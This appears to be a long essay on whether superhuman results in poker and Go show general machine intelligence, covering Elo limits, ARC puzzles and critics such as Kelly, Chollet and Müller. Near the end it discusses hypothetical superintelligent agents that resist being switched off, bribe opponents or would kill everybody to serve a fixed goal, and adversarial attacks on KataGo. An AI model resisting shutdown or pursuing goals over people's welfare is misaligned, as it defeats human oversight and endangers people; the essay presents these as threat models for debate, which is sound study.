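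DeepStack also uses a neural network to avoid calculating to the end of the game. The network takes the pot, the shared cards and the probabilities of both players' hands, and returns a value for every hand that either player might hold, rather than a single number like AlphaGo's. Moravčík and colleagues trained the main networks on 11 million random poker situations, without any human games. DeepStack solved each decision in under five seconds on one graphics card.

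In November and December 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played DeepStack online, one-on-one. Over 44,852 hands, DeepStack won an average of 492 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand. Luck could explain much of such a result, because bad deals can leave the better player behind even after thousands of hands. Moravčík and colleagues therefore used a correction called AIVAT. When a card or one of the program's own random choices changes the estimated value of its position, AIVAT subtracts that change from the result. Since good and bad luck cancel out on average, this does not favour either side. The correction reduced the standard deviation by 85 per cent, which makes 3,000 hands about as informative as 130,000 uncorrected ones.

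The corrected margin was 486 mbb, with a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 40, compared with plus or minus 220 for the raw figure. The correction reversed the result for Martin Sturc, who ranked first among the professionals in the corrected results. He won 515 mbb from DeepStack in actual chips but was 70 mbb behind after the AIVAT correction, a deficit too small to be statistically significant. DeepStack had a significant lead over each of the other ten people who completed the requested 3,000 hands.

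The result has two weaknesses as a comparison with the best human players. Only a third of the professionals finished, and prizes went only to the top three. Brown and Sandholm also point out that the professionals were not specialists in the two-player game.

Libratus faced four such specialists at a Pittsburgh casino in January 2017. They played 120,000 hands in 20 days and split 200,000 dollars, with each player's share depending on how much better he did against the program than the worst of the four. Libratus won by 147 mbb and beat all four individually. If the hands are independent, the probability of such a result arising by chance is about 0.0002. The organizers reduced the effect of luck by dealing each hand twice, giving the person in one match the cards that the program got in another.

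Libratus computed more of its strategy in advance than DeepStack did. It began with a "blueprint", a strategy for a simplified version of the game that it had computed by playing against itself. From the third betting round onwards, and sometimes earlier, it calculated a more detailed strategy for the current situation. If the opponent bet an amount that the simplified game didn't include, Libratus calculated a response to that exact amount.

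Its third component was called a "self-improver". Each night it looked for bet sizes that the professionals had often used and the blueprint had left out, and computed responses to add to the blueprint. It filled gaps in the poker strategy but did not improve the method it used, which Brown and Sandholm had written, so it was less like Good's intelligence explosion than its name suggests.

### Six players and a missing guarantee

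Most people play poker at a table with more than two players, where the theory is much weaker. Researchers know of no efficient way to find an equilibrium in such games, and even if each player found one, they might find different ones. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which everybody picks a place on a ring and wants to be far from the others. With three players on a clock face, 12, 4 and 8 form an equilibrium, and so do 2, 6 and 10. If two players choose 12 and 8 from the first equilibrium and the third chooses 2 from the second, the gaps are two, four and six hours instead of four each, so the result is not an equilibrium.

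Counterfactual regret minimization is therefore not guaranteed to find an equilibrium in six-player poker, and finding one would not guarantee against losing. Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus anyway and judged it by whether it beat people. Pluribus also has a blueprint from self-play and improves on it during the hand. To avoid the always-rock mistake, its search lets each player continue in four ways: with the blueprint, or with a version of it that folds more often, calls more often or raises more often, so a strategy that works against only one of these will do badly.

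In one test of Pluribus, thirteen professionals, each with over a million dollars in career winnings, took turns playing in groups of five against a single copy. In a second test, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies, which could not collude.

| | DeepStack | Libratus | Pluribus, one copy | Pluribus, five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at the table | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
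| People in total | 33 | 4 | 13 | 2 |
| Hands | 44,852 | 120,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Margin (mbb) | 486 | 147 | 48 | 32 |
| Correction for luck | AIVAT | Mirrored deals | AIVAT | AIVAT |

The programs can't be ranked by their margins, because the opponents and the games differ. The evidence for Pluribus is also weaker than the word "superhuman" in the paper's title suggests. Its lead of 48 mbb has a standard error of 25. Brown and Sandholm tested only whether Pluribus was ahead, and found a probability of 0.028 that chance alone would produce so large a lead. The two-sided test used for DeepStack would double that to 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. In the experiment with five copies of Pluribus, the probability was 0.014, or 0.028 by the two-sided test, so the two experiments together make a good case. But Ferguson's deficit of 25 mbb could easily have been due to chance.

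### Two rankings of the same programs

A single rating works well for chess and Go programs, but there are at least two ways to rank poker programs, and they can give different orders. One uses the programs' results against one another. The other uses exploitability, which is how much a program would lose to an opponent who knew its strategy and played the best response to it. The exploitability of an equilibrium strategy in two-player poker is zero.

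Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for the full no-limit game, but Moravčík and colleagues used a method that gives a lower bound. Three programs from recent computer poker competitions would lose at least 3,302, 4,020 and 4,675 mbb. The first two had practically tied when they played each other. Measured by exploitability, all three rank below a program that folds every hand, which can never lose more than 750 mbb.

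The method lost to DeepStack by more than 350 mbb and found no weakness in it, though a cleverer opponent might. Libratus had beaten the best earlier programs in a match, but nobody had shown that DeepStack could. So even within one game, with money as the score, "better" can mean either harder to exploit or more successful against other programs. A forecaster who puts all of intelligence on a single scale has to choose among many more meanings.

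### From a list of games to everything else

Journalists immediately added poker to the list of games machines had won. In February 2017, The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold* reported, "Poker now joins chess, Jeopardy, go". Nautilus continued its headline *Computers Beat Humans at Poker* with "Next Up: Everything Else?" Nautilus was right to leave that as a question, but the inference is tempting because machines had won every time somebody had pronounced a game too hard for them, and each new game seemed closer to ordinary life. Brown and Sandholm named negotiation, business strategy, cybersecurity and military planning as uses for their techniques.

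Whether the list supports a prediction about other domains depends on how its items were chosen. Imagine 100 domains, and suppose that machines can win only in the 20 that take little compute to simulate. If researchers picked seven domains at random, machines would win all seven about once in 200,000 tries. If researchers picked only from the 20, machines would win all seven every time. Machines would also win all seven if they could win in all 100 domains, so when researchers pick only from the 20, seven wins are no evidence of whether machines can win in the other 80.

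Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, called board games a logical place for AI to start because all the information is in view, according to Scientific American. The games on the list mostly have fixed rules, a clear score and simulations that take little computation, and counterfactual regret minimization needs all three. The program has to replay a hand with a different bet and calculate exactly what it would have won. A negotiator cannot rerun last week's meeting with a lower opening offer. Both sides in a negotiation may also gain from a deal, so the guarantee against losing no longer applies. Brown and Sandholm are right that their mathematics is not specific to cards, but before applying it elsewhere, somebody would have to write down the possible moves, what each side knows and what each outcome is worth.

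*Jeopardy!* does not fit this objection well, because IBM's Watson won the quiz show in 2011 by finding answers in a large body of text, which a program cannot learn to do from simulated games. Poker also made the list more varied. Chess, shogi and Go are two-player games with full information, whereas poker hides some information and Pluribus played it with more than two players. This variety is better evidence than another board game would have been, though three shared features remained.

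Researchers had to replace the way AlphaZero searches and values positions to win at poker. If AlphaZero had learned the game unchanged, the victory would have suggested that one general method was spreading from domain to domain. Poker is instead good evidence that people can keep finding methods for well-defined games, which is Moravec's flood of separate programs, but it is little evidence of how broad any one program is. Some victories in other games did not last. Programs had beaten top players at the video games *Dota 2* and *StarCraft II*, but Brown and Sandholm noted in 2019 that people had since learned to beat them.

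In the introduction to *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil gives a broader list of breakthroughs that came sooner than experts expected, "from mastering games like Jeopardy! and Go" to driving cars, writing essays, passing bar exams and diagnosing cancer. The list doesn't mention poker, but it is better evidence than games alone, because a patient or a city street is harder to simulate than a hand of cards. However, it leaves out breakthroughs that came later than expected or not at all, and several different kinds of system produced the ones it includes.

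Kurzweil uses the list only to illustrate a trend in the price of computing. He calculates that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005. Poker fits that trend less neatly than Go does. Pluribus's blueprint took eight days to compute on one server and cost about $144, and the program ran on two ordinary processors during play. AlphaGo had used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips against Lee Sedol. Cheap hardware helped, but much of the poker programs' success came from better algorithms, which Kurzweil also mentions as a cause of recent progress.

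His book also contains a good counterexample to the induction. In 1979 expert evaluators found that MYCIN, a program that recommended treatments for infections, did at least as well as any of the physicians they compared it with. Machines had apparently begun to master medicine. But people had written MYCIN's rules by hand, and as Kurzweil explains, each new rule could interact badly with those already there. Ten rules can combine in 1,023 ways, and a hundred rules in more than 10³⁰. Eventually, when programmers fixed one mistake, they caused several others, and the approach never spread far beyond narrow problems.

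### What people carried over

*Student of Games* (2021) later combined the methods for Go and poker in one algorithm for games with and without hidden information. The algorithm pairs guided search and self-play with the kind of game-theoretic reasoning that the poker programs used. It reached strong play in chess and Go. It also beat the strongest openly available program at two-player no-limit hold'em and the best previous program at *Scotland Yard*, a board game in which detectives hunt a fugitive whose position is mostly hidden. Its designers proved that it approaches perfect play as computing power and the capacity of its networks increase.

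They call this a step towards "truly general algorithms for arbitrary environments", which recalls Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. The method is more general because one procedure now covers games that had needed two. But like AlphaZero, it needs separate training for each game, and all four games still have fixed rules and a score.

The poker programs also showed the benefit of calculating during play. For almost twenty years, poker programmers had used nearly all their computing power to prepare a strategy before the match. Moravčík and colleagues tested a strategy of this kind that distinguished every hand but allowed few bet sizes. It took about 14 processor-years to compute and filled almost two terabytes, yet an opponent who used other bet sizes could still win at least 2,403 mbb from it. Brown and Sandholm tested Libratus against their best earlier program. Using only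 the strategy it had prepared beforehand, Libratus lost by 8 mbb, which was within the margin of error. When it also worked out new strategies during the hand, it won by 63 mbb.

Searching during play was not new, since chess and Go programs had always done it. Poker offered a before-and-after comparison because its programs had long played without it. Language models in the early 2020s similarly began to answer at once, usually, however hard the question. After Pluribus, Brown said in Scientific American's *Humans Fold* that it was time to "close the books on poker" and look further. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on o1, a model released the following year that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI found that o1's results improved with more training and with more time to reason.

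Libratus and o1 share only that general principle. Libratus searched a tree of legal bets and balanced its play across all the hands it might hold, whereas o1 generates text and has no table of regrets. None of the poker programs' skill carried over to the language model, and Libratus could not have applied its skill even to chess. Brown, not the programs, recognized that a lesson from one domain might apply in another.

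## 2017 to 2021: the case against inferring general superiority from single domains

The victories in Go and poker persuaded many people that machines would soon be generally smarter than humans. Between 2017 and 2021, some critics argued that "smarter than humans" has no meaning, while others accepted that it has one but denied that winning at a game is evidence of general superiority.

### Kelly and the missing ladder

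Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, made the most sweeping objection in 2017 in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". He wrote that people picture intelligence as a ladder, much as they once pictured evolution, with fish below reptiles and reptiles below mammals. An accurate chart of evolution puts all living species on the rim of a disk, because they have all been evolving for equally long. Nobody has a measurement that would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence either. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways.

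The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), accepted part of this. He thought it meaningless to compare the intelligence of AlphaGo with that of Google's search engine. But he pointed out that a machine could surpass people in every relevant dimension, and would then be smarter even by Kelly's standard. Such dominance does not require intelligence to be a single scale.

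Russell also argued that a machine could have power over people without surpassing them in every mental ability. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, it would therefore be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees survive only because people let them.

The example is a good answer to anyone reassured by the lack of a single scale. It also suggests that control depends on particular abilities, even if many others are missing, but it doesn't show which abilities matter. A person alone in a forest has little power over a group of chimpanzees. People gained their power through language, tools and cooperation over many generations, and skill at Go does not obviously belong among these.

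Kelly had a stronger argument, which does not depend on whether intelligence is a single scale. Engineers cannot optimize everything at once, so he expected a general-purpose mind to do many things fairly well but to lose to specialists at each of them. He noted that after two centuries of industry, no single machine could beat an average person at every physical task. But this trade-off only constrains minds with equal resources. Suppose that skill at a task equals the resources devoted to it. A person who splits 100 units between two tasks scores 50 at each, and a specialist with 100 units scores 100 at one task and 0 at the other. A machine with 300 units can score 150 at both, which beats the person and the specialist at everything. The trade-off suggests that specialized machines will need fewer resources for a given task, but not that a general machine cannot surpass people.

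Kelly also asked why human intelligence could not already be close to the maximum, since no other physical quantity is infinite. Russell listed the point about infinity among arguments that hardly merit refutation, and a finite limit can still be far above human ability, as AlphaGo Zero showed in Go. Yudkowsky and Soares, on their If Anyone Builds It page, agree with critics such as Davis that intelligence is not one quantity. They also grant that progress can run into bottlenecks and that gains in intelligence may not bring matching gains in power. But they argue that none of this would stop machines near the human range, because machines lack some of the limitations of brains. That seems right, but it leaves open how soon machines will get past the bottlenecks.

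Kelly asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, and the reply unexpectedly gave some support to Kelly's own view of its speed. Kurzweil said that AI improves by levels, each of which takes exponentially more computation and complexity to reach. Suppose each new level needs ten times as much computing power as the last, and the available power grows tenfold every five years. Machines then gain one level every five years, which is steady progress rather than an explosion. Kurzweil still stood by his date of 2029 because he thought there were not many levels left, but nobody can check that without a way to say how much one level is worth.

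### Dreyfus, Mitchell and the first step

Kelly doubted that there is a general scale of intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had long doubted that work on narrow tasks moves machines towards general intelligence. He used Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that researchers had been "inching along a continuum" since their first programs, so that any improvement counted as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

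In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the objection and applied it to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. She listed Deep Blue, Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 among the systems that people had greeted as first steps towards general AI. Much of her evidence is historical. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, and a year later Claude Shannon expected robots close to those of science fiction within ten or fifteen years. Funding fell sharply in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. Several car companies promised self-driving cars for 2020, but none delivered them.

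Like Dreyfus, Mitchell thinks the usual obstacle is common sense, the background knowledge that people use without noticing and that programmers therefore fail to supply. She also warns that researchers name their tests after the abilities they hope to measure. Programs had outscored people on a test called the General Language Understanding Evaluation, which led to a headline that a Microsoft model had outperformed humans at understanding language. But a program can do well on such tests by using shortcuts, patterns in the data that lead to right answers for the wrong reasons. For example, if questions containing the word "not" usually have the answer "no", a program can score well by looking for "not".

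The monkey comparison cannot show whether a particular advance will lead to further ones. A rocket that climbs one kilometre is also far from the moon, but its builders can use the same engines, fuel and controls in the next rocket. Whether a new program is more like the monkey or the rocket depends on how much of it the next program will reuse. Deep Blue was like the monkey, because almost none of its builders' work was useful for Go. GPT-3 has turned out to be more like the rocket. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that a later model in the series, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks, and also beat the video game *Pokémon FireRed*.

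The record of forecasts has also become less one-sided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the ethics of AI, as revised in early 2026, says that most predictions of the previous five years were underestimates. It also mentions a dispute over whether fully autonomous cars have already arrived. But it includes an example that supports Mitchell. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better within five years, but nearly a decade later it had not.

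### Brooks and the Frisbee

The roboticist Rodney Brooks explained in 2017 why people make this kind of mistake so easily. In an essay on errors in predicting AI, he distinguished performance, which is what a system did on a task, from competence, the broader ability we would expect of a person who did the same thing. If someone tells us that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume that they also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies, whether a person can eat one, and whether a three-month-old baby could join in. Programs in 2017 could give the photograph the same caption but could not answer any of these questions.

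The inference is safe with people because those who can recognize a game of Frisbee have usually seen one, handled the disc, and met some babies. A program trained only to match photographs with captions had none of this experience. Chalmers warned about correlations between abilities, so Brooks's point extends that warning to single tasks.

A common reply is that critics discount every task a machine masters, as they did with arithmetic and chess. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, answered that nobody is born knowing chess. A person who plays it well must have learned it using a general ability that could also have helped them learn many other things. A chess program may have got its skill in a completely different way. He thinks people who complain about moving goalposts confuse the intelligence of the researchers with that of the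 program they produced.

This answer is convincing for Deep Blue, but it shows only that inferring a machine's competence from its performance requires knowing which abilities usually occur together in that type of machine. Language models that accept images can now answer all of the Frisbee questions, so someone who sees one caption the photograph and assumes it can also say whether a Frisbee is edible will be right.

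### Chollet's definition

Chollet went further than Brooks, arguing that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself to learn a broad range of new tasks. In a 2017 essay he had already argued that intelligence is always specialized for particular problems and surroundings, and that an intelligence explosion was therefore implausible. Yudkowsky replied that people are still far more general than chimpanzees, and that his argument needs no more generality than that.

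In 2019 Chollet turned the objection into a measure. Researchers can "buy" as much skill as they like, he wrote, with unlimited training data or with knowledge that they build in. AlphaGo Zero had both, in the form of millions of practice games and the tree search and rules that its programmers supplied. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task, leaving aside some weights and averages, the score is

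generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet expresses all three as fractions of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Legg and Hutter also used shortest program length to measure complexity.

- *Generalization difficulty* is the share of that program that one could not get from the best short program for the training situations.
- *Priors* are the share that the system already had at the start.
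- *Experience* is the share that it took in from its training.

Suppose the shortest program for a task has 1,000 bits, and 500 of them deal with situations that do not come up in training. The generalization difficulty is then 0.5. One system starts with 100 bits of relevant knowledge and takes in another 150, so it scores 0.5 / 0.25, or 2. Another starts with 400 and takes in 600, so it scores 0.5 / 1, or 0.5. If both end up performing equally well, they get the same score on a test of skill, but the first is four times as intelligent as the second on this task by Chollet's measure. If training covers everything that will come up, the generalization difficulty is 0, so even a system with perfect skill scores 0.

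A system's intelligence is the average of such scores over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much each task matters. One system can therefore be more intelligent than another over one range of tasks and less intelligent over a different one, so the definition doesn't place all minds on a single scale. Like Legg and Hutter's definition, it is hard to apply because no general method can find the shortest program. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, praises the definition but questions whether the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning.

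A more important reply for the singularity hypothesis is that skill gained from training data or built-in knowledge can change the world as much as any other skill. If a company could use them to give a machine superhuman skill at designing AI systems, step 2 of Good's argument would hold, even though Chollet might give the machine a low score. His distinction still matters if good research depends on problems that nobody has met before, because then training data and built-in knowledge can't supply the whole skill in advance.

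### The ARC puzzles

Chollet designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to fit his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to keep only the largest shape. The puzzles assume little beyond what young children know, such as that objects hold together and can be counted. Each puzzle has its own rule, so the few examples are supposed to be the only relevant experience a solver gets.

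The original puzzles remained hard for AI systems for several years, but *PotARCin* (2026) describes them as nearly saturated. ARC-AGI-2 followed, with harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games with no stated rules or goal, so the player must discover both by trial and error.

Machines improved greatly on the newer versions during 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85 per cent on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in that year's competition, which published its results on 4 December. The winning score a year earlier was 24 per cent. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, obtained one score with its standard software and the other with an adapter for OpenAI's own system.

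| Test | System | Setup | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Winner of the 2025 competition | Competition | 24.03 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Yi-Chia Chen, winner in 2026 | Competition | 91.25 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Tufa Labs, winner in 2026 | Competition | 72.56 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard software | 62.7 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider's adapter | 99.9 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider's adapter | 100 |

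The competition severely limits computing power, so Tufa Labs' score is not directly comparable with OpenAI's. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the run that scored 62.7 per cent cost about $26,000.

OpenAI had also found in July that results depended on the setup. GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first that OpenAI was puzzled, since the model had solved open problems in mathematics. Its score tripled after OpenAI changed two settings, one to let the model keep its earlier reasoning and the other to compact its history when it grew too long. Sol then solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

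This is the reverse of the mistake Brooks described. The low score might have suggested that the model could not learn an unfamiliar game, but much of its trouble was that it could not remember what it had already tried. OpenAI also does not appear to have supplied the added skill itself, because a memory of earlier moves contains no prior knowledge of the game.

The competition entries are harder to classify. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a freely available language model and compressed to run on a few graphics cards. In ARC-AGI-3 it tries short series of actions to test its guesses about the rules, then writes the confirmed rules and rejected guesses into files to consult later. It scored 75.56 on that test's public leaderboard and 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2. Frieder did not train it on the test games, so it learned each game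 while playing, much as Chollet intended. But two of the selected entries, one for each test, used networks trained further with reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the results to many design and training choices together, so some of the efficiency comes from the engineering.

A system's efficiency also depends on what one counts. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC can differ more than a thousandfold in cost efficiency. ARC Prize likewise plots each system's score against its cost per task. Chollet's formula doesn't measure cost. A solver might need only three examples and still use a huge amount of computation to process them.

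Machines can now learn a new rule from a few examples, but this may not amount to general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the worry that ARC measures aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. *PotARCin* asks whether a system that gives the right answer has acquired the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related tasks. If it has not, then success on ARC is another victory in a single domain, which is the kind of evidence Chollet designed ARC to replace.

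### Müller and the total order

In the 2020 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vincent Müller wrote that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to assume a total order of intelligent agents. This soon drew the objection that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence assumes no such order. The objection is correct, since the definition does not rank the best chess program against the best poker program. But Müller's criticism still applies to Bostrom's growth equation, which needs a number for intelligence.

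A defender could add that a total order may be a harmless approximation for the machines that people actually build. An AI company gains little from improving a system's best ability if the system keeps failing at something else, so it has a reason to work on whatever the system does worst. This would tend to even out the abilities, but only where customers notice a weakness and engineers know how to fix it.

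The revised entry no longer contains Müller's sentence. It still warns against equating intelligence with processing power, and it describes superintelligent systems as ones that surpass "the human level of intelligence", without discussing whether that level is one quantity or many. It gives no reason for removing the sentence, so the change is not evidence that Müller has withdrawn the criticism.

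### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

By 2021 Müller had developed another objection. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examined an argument that they found in Bostrom and others:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could wipe out humanity.

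They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, so the conclusion does not follow. The claim about goals, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, holds for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. The claim about losing control requires *general* intelligence, which they take to include the ability to reflect on goals and revise them.

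Müller and Cannon use game programs as their example of instrumental intelligence by itself. AlphaGo is already superhuman at reaching its goal, but it endangers nobody because it has no information about anything beyond the board. They call what a problem-solver treats as relevant its "frame". An adult playing chess with a child can step outside the frame of the game, decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. The adult can also stop playing if something more important comes up. A chess program can only search for a better move. If they are right, further improvement at games does not bring a program closer to the general intelligence that the singularity claim requires.

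Müller and Cannon then imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved Go player. People who worry about superintelligence expect such a machine to realize that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think of bribery could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no principled way to separate the thoughts it can have from those it cannot.

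Brooks had similarly claimed that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing for people. Russell answered that such a program might be well aware of the problems and have no reason to care.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, worked out this kind of answer in detail. He regards all intelligence as instrumental, because he cannot think of any part of it that would not serve some goal. He also separates being able to consider a thought from concluding that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing everybody would be bad, apart from any effect on its games. But if the only thing it counts as bad is winning fewer games, it will conclude that killing everybody would not be bad in itself. Greater intelligence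 does not make an agent more likely to accept every thought, since a cleverer agent is less likely, for example, to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

Reflecting on its goals would not normally change them either, because the machine would judge any new goal by the one it already has. If its goal is to make paperclips, it will choose the goal that would lead to the most paperclips, which is usually its current one. Häggström allows for exceptions. A stronger machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker switches to protecting ecosystems, and promise to make a huge number of paperclips if it does. The paperclip maker would then switch because that would lead to more paperclips.

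Häggström concedes that his answer would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He is sceptical but does not rule it out. Even then, people would be safe only if the true morality favoured keeping them alive.

Häggström's reply is strong on goals but does much less to restore AlphaGo as evidence. His imaginary Go player can think about bribes and morality only because he has assumed that it is superintelligent, with all the cognitive abilities that people have. In a footnote he calls intelligence multidimensional, and says it increases when at least one dimension improves and none declines. By that standard, which is dominance, a program that improves at Go becomes more intelligent, but it can keep improving forever without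 becoming able to think about anything else. Müller and Cannon describe this as a missing kind of intelligence, and Häggström could describe it as a long list of missing abilities, but on either description somebody still has to supply what is missing.

ARC-AGI-3 tests a small part of what AlphaGo lacks, because it requires players to work out the goal as well as how to reach it. But they never have to decide whether the game is worth playing, and a player that stopped to do something more worthwhile would get a low score.

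## 2022 to 2024: superhuman Go programs that amateurs could beat

Critics of the singularity hypothesis mostly accepted that machines had surpassed people at Go, and asked what this showed about other domains. In 2022 researchers trained a program that beat one of the strongest Go programs in nearly every game but lost to beginners. Their result casts doubt on whether skill at even one game can be measured on a single scale.

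### What an Elo rating assumes

The Elo system gives each player one number. If two players have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of player A, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, and a player who leads by 400 points has an expected score of 1/1.1, or about 0.91. After each game, the system changes a player's rating by a fixed multiple, often 32, of the difference between the actual and the expected score. With a multiple of 32, a player with a 400-point lead gains about 3 points for a win and drops about 29 for a loss.

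The formula assumes that odds multiply. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. So if A is a 10-to-1 favourite against B, and B is a 10-to-1 favourite against C, A must be a 100-to-1 favourite against C.

Real results can break this rule mildly or badly. If A is only a 20-to-1 favourite against C, the players still have a clear order, but no ratings reproduce all three odds. According to *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022), real-world games are usually like this, transitive but not additive. If C usually beats A, however, the players have no order, as with rock, paper and scissors.

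In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) showed that Elo ratings can fit a set of results if and only if, for any three players A, B and C, the logarithms of the odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A add up to zero. They found that this condition clearly failed for three Go programs: a version of AlphaGo with its value network, a version with its policy network, and an older program called Zen.

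| Result | Actual frequency (%) | Elo prediction (%) | Prediction with two extra numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70 | 41 | 72 |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100 | 67 | 98 |
| Zen beats value version | 60 | 42 | 55 |

Elo gives the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The last column comes from an extended system that describes each player's strength with three numbers instead of one: a rating, x and y. The system adds x₁y₂ − y₁x₂ to the difference between the first player's rating and the second's. Rock, paper and scissors can be given the same rating and (x, y) arrows 120 degrees apart, so that the extra term favours the winner in every pairing.

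### A program trained to beat one opponent

The computer scientist David Wu first developed KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. It works much like AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

The adversary trained against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to later ones that searched more. It learned only from its own side of the games. It could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to the network's weights.

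The first adversary beat KataGo's network without search in 99.9 per cent of games by exploiting the scoring rules. It left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without removing them, so the game ended and the territory did not count for KataGo. Wang and colleagues stopped this with a rule that kept KataGo from passing too early. They then trained a second adversary, which used a different method.

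The table gives its results against KataGo without the extra rule. "Visits" measure how much KataGo searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo is superhuman beyond about 128 visits.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72 |

More search helped KataGo, but it still lost games at ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer. Wang and colleagues let it search a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move every time. The adversary used 600 visits per move, and its training took 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

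In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The adversary starts by placing a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join up into a ring, which the adversary then slowly encircles. KataGo could easily save its stones, for example by capturing the small group inside, but its network rates the ring as safe. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until just before the adversary captures the ring, often until one move before.

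People can use the same plan. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, was an amateur one level below the top amateur rank, according to TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI*. He studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 out of 15 games against a KataGo program that was the strongest on a public Go server. Lee Sedol had called such programs an "entity that cannot be defeated", as Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) recall in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

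Pelrine was a strong player, and he exploited a weakness that a program had already found. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals practiced with it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before.

### Why no rating fits

The adversary is a poor Go player. In the researchers' published records, *Human games*, the novice Tony Wang beats it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The adversary played more than 2,300 games on a public server and reached about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank.

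The results therefore form a cycle. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. No set of Elo ratings can predict all three results, because each winner would need a higher rating than the loser, which is impossible in a cycle.

Wang and colleagues rated KataGo with 512 visits at about 4,500 points, when the best human player had 3,845. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of its games against KataGo, which corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, so its rating should be at least 5,100. A player with that rating would lose to the best human player in fewer than one game in 1,500, but the adversary lost to a novice.

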